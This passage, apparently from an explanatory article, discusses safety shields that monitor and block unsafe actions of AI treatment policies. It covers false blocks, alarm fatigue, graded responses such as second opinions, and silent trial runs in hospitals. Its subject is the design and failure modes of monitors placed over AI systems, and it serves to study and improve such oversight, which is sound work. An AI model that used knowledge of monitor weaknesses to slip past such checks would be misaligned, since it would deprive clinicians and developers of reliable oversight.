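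False blocks can do even more harm in medicine. Suppose a shield blocks every lethal dose from policy B, but also 1 per cent of its ordinary doses. In 10,000 decisions, it prevents one death and blocks about 100 doses that patients needed. If more than one in 100 of those blocks led to a death through withheld treatment, the shield would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The car can usually stop, but a patient has no equivalent safe state. Withholding a vasopressor from someone with very low blood pressure is itself dangerous. A medical shield could keep the current dose and call a doctor, but in this example 100 of every 101 calls would be false alarms. Staff who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue, so the shield could protect patients much less than its detection rate suggests.

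Developers can limit these drawbacks by matching the response to the reliability of the warning. Cheng and colleagues took their three-second horizon from research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, where a false alarm has very minor consequences. A noisy medical monitor could similarly prompt a second opinion instead of blocking a dose. In the ward simulation, doctors requested a second opinion in 57 per cent of cases after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice. Developers could then reserve hard braking and blocked doses for violations of precise limits.

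A hospital could also run a shield silently, recording what it would have blocked while doctors treat patients as usual. Doctors could review those cases to estimate how often its blocks are wrong before it can withhold anything. Each block they judged correct would give the developer a counterexample without harming a patient.
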